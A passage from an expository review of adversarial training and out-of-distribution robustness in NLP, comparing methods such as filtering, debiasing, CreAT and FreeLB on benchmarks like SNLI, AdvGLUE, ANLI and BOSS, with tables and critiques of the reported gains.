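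The inference model was RoBERTa, trained on SNLI. The question-answering model was BERT, trained on Natural Questions and tested on six datasets from other domains. Debiasing discourages a model from relying on known shortcuts. Filtering removes the 90% of examples that are easiest to answer by shortcuts. "Altered" is the average accuracy on test sentences changed by six automatic methods.

| Training | Inference, SNLI | Inference, unfamiliar tests | Inference, altered | Questions, same source | Questions, new domains | Questions, altered |
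|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 | 61.74 | 79.65 | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 |
| Extra datasets | 87.8 | 63.30 | 80.00 | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 |
| Random word edits | 87.2 | 63.14 | 79.97 | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.37 | 80.07 | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 65.75 | 64.25 | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 |

Filtering does best on the unfamiliar inference tests, but its whole gain comes from the one that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built to expose the lexical-overlap shortcut. On the other seven tests, filtering raised accuracy on four and lowered it on three, and the average stayed at 68.4%. Its main benefit was therefore that the model depended less on shared words. In question answering, where removing shortcuts did not help in this way, filtering lowered scores in new domains by more than 11 points.

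Adding five more question-answering datasets raised accuracy on questions from new domains by almost 10 points, far more than A2T or PGD-AT gained on Yelp. The extra data gave the model more varied text and, unless the schedule was shorter, more training steps. Accuracy on altered questions rose by only 1.4 points.

Gokhale and colleagues also varied the size of the training set and report that accuracy on unfamiliar digits and robustness to attacks rose together. More data could improve both separately, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model robust will help it in new domains.

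### Aiming the attack at the encoder

An attack on the embeddings may fool a model's output layer while barely changing what the encoder produces. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* reports that this happens on harder tasks such as commonsense reasoning, where ordinary adversarial training often lowers accuracy. The paper proposes CreAT, which chooses the perturbation

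$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; D\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big) - \tau\cos\big(h(x), h(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input's embeddings, $D$ measures how far the prediction is from the correct label $y$, and $h$ is the encoder's output. The second term, weighted by $\tau$, rewards perturbations that change the direction of this output. If $\tau$ is zero, CreAT is ordinary adversarial training.

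When fine-tuning BERT, adding the new term to adversarial training made little difference on MNLI, a test of natural language inference. Accuracy was 85.3% with CreAT, 85.2% with adversarial training, 84.3% with ordinary training and 84.1% with random noise. The gain was larger on DREAM, a test of understanding dialogues, where CreAT scored 66.4%, adversarial training 64.0% and ordinary training 63.0%.

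CreAT's results on adversarial benchmarks come from a longer procedure, in which the researchers continued an encoder's pretraining with CreAT for 100,000 steps on web text and then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. They tested it on ANLI and on AdvGLUE, which combines automatically altered GLUE examples with human-written ones. They report AdvGLUE scores on the development set for BERT and on the test set for DeBERTa, a later encoder.

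| Model | AdvGLUE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 35.4 | 47.4 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned with FreeLB | 37.6 | – |
| BERT-base, 100,000 more ordinary steps | 36.4 | – |
| BERT-base, 100,000 steps with CreAT | 39.1 | 49.7 |
| DeBERTa-large | 59.1 | 68.1 |
| DeBERTa-large, 100,000 steps with CreAT | 61.1 | 69.3 |

Most papers lack a control like the BERT run with more ordinary pretraining steps. Longer pretraining alone accounts for 1 of the 3.7 points gained on AdvGLUE, leaving 2.7 for CreAT. But the two runs match in steps, not in compute. Each CreAT step takes about three passes, because the model processes the original text, computes the attack and then processes the perturbed text. FreeLB came within 1.5 points of CreAT without any extra pretraining.

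The ANLI results have no such control, so the gains may partly come from longer pretraining. BERT's scores, averaged over five runs, rose by 4.1, 1.4 and 1.5 points on ANLI's three rounds. The last two gains are less certain because the reported spread between runs on those rounds was 0.6 to 1.1. The models also trained on ANLI's own training data, so the test questions are hard but come from a familiar source.

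DeBERTa's average on AdvGLUE rose, but its accuracy fell on three of the six tests, including a drop from 78.9% to 72.0% on RTE. The other two were the MNLI tests.

### Fifteen unfamiliar test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier evaluations were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition and question answering. Each task has one large training set and three test sets that differ clearly from it. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods for improving robustness, mostly on T5-base, which produces its answers as text.

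FreeLB did best, improving accuracy or F1 on 9 of the 15 test sets. If it had no real effect, it would do at least that well about 30% of the time. Grouping the scores by kind of test gives a clearer picture:

| Kind of test | Test sets | Improved by FreeLB | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources | 11 | 7 | +0.66 |
| Adversarially collected (DynaSent, ANLI, AdversarialQA) | 3 | 1 | +0.13 |
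| Automatic attack (AdvCivil) | 1 | 1 | +6.08 |

Within the first group, the changes range from a loss of 2.44 points at finding names in news text to a gain of 3.88 on inference about contracts. Yuan and colleagues give one score per method, so some of this range may come from variation between runs. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline.

FreeLB's large gain on AdvCivil, a set of altered online comments, is doubtful for two reasons. First, ordinary fine-tuning scores 57.47% on it in one table and 50.67% in another that is supposed to repeat the first, a difference larger than FreeLB's gain. Second, Yuan and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the original comments tend to do worse on AdvCivil, and FreeLB lowered accuracy on the original comments by 1.5 points.

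The balance of labels may matter too. T0-3B, without any task training, scored 10.60% on the original comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil. Labeling almost every comment toxic would give roughly these scores if most AdvCivil comments are toxic and most of the original ones are not. A classifier could therefore gain on AdvCivil just by predicting "toxic" more often.

The toxicity results show a further sign of errors. The scores for random word edits match those for ordinary fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four datasets, which suggests that someone copied them by mistake.

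### Small training sets

Adversarial training seems to help most when labelled data are scarce. *Small Data, Big Noise* tested a single round of attack on a small part of Banking77, a dataset of customer requests with 77 possible intents. Average accuracy across clean text and three kinds of word-level noise rose by 19.6 points with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the model, and by 0.9 points with full fine-tuning.

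In another experiment, the gain from adversarial training for BERT with LoRA almost disappeared as the training set grew. With 5% of the training data, accuracy on clean text rose from 36.29% to 43.30%, with spreads between runs of 3.89 and 2.57 points, respectively. With all the data, it rose from 91.56% to 91.77%, a gain of 0.21 points, which is smaller than the 0.51-point spread between the adversarial runs.

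Tuning could explain part of these gains. On 1,000 examples, the researchers tried 21 combinations of perturbation type and size, with accuracy ranging from about 2% to 72.86%. They reported the best result as the method's accuracy for that amount of data, compared with 66.42% for ordinary LoRA. A fair comparison would give ordinary LoRA a similar search, for example over learning rates, and enough extra training to offset the additional pass that each adversarial update needs. The consistent gains the paper reports in new domains, on sarcasm detection and on inference across genres, need the same checks.

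The benefit also depends on the task. With 200 training examples, FreeLB raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 from 68.09 to 76.57 on questions about tweets. On SQuAD, it lowered a smaller Llama model's share of exactly correct answers from 58.92% to 57.00%.

### Larger models

On BOSS, changing the model often made more difference than changing the training method. T5-base scored 36.19% on ANLI after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, barely above guessing, and 36.13% with FreeLB. T5-3B, a larger version, scored 45.97% after ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 50.88% with a few worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

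The better of text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, using the best prompt for each test, beat the small fine-tuned models on 9 of the 15 unfamiliar test sets. These general-purpose models did worse on data like the small models' training set. On MNLI, text-davinci-003 scored at most 71.21%, compared with 89.40% for T5-base. Yuan and colleagues caution that the general-purpose models may have seen the test data during pretraining, so the test sets may not be unfamiliar to them. Both general-purpose models are several generations old, so the comparison probably understates what current ones can do.

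*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends BOSS among other benchmarks. It also describes evidence from OODRobustBench, which measures how well protection against attacks holds up when the data changes. Models lose much of their protection on unfamiliar data, but the models most robust on familiar data tend to remain the most robust.

Small classifiers were still easy to fool in a more recent comparison. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used mathematics problems rewritten to be misleading to test methods for recognising what a user wants. RoBERTa classified 10.60% of the easiest set correctly and 5.60% of the medium one. Methods that used larger Qwen language models without training a classifier scored much higher, but a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model without post-training scored near zero with almost every method. The researchers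 built these prompts as a stress test, so the scores don't show how often the methods would fail on ordinary requests.
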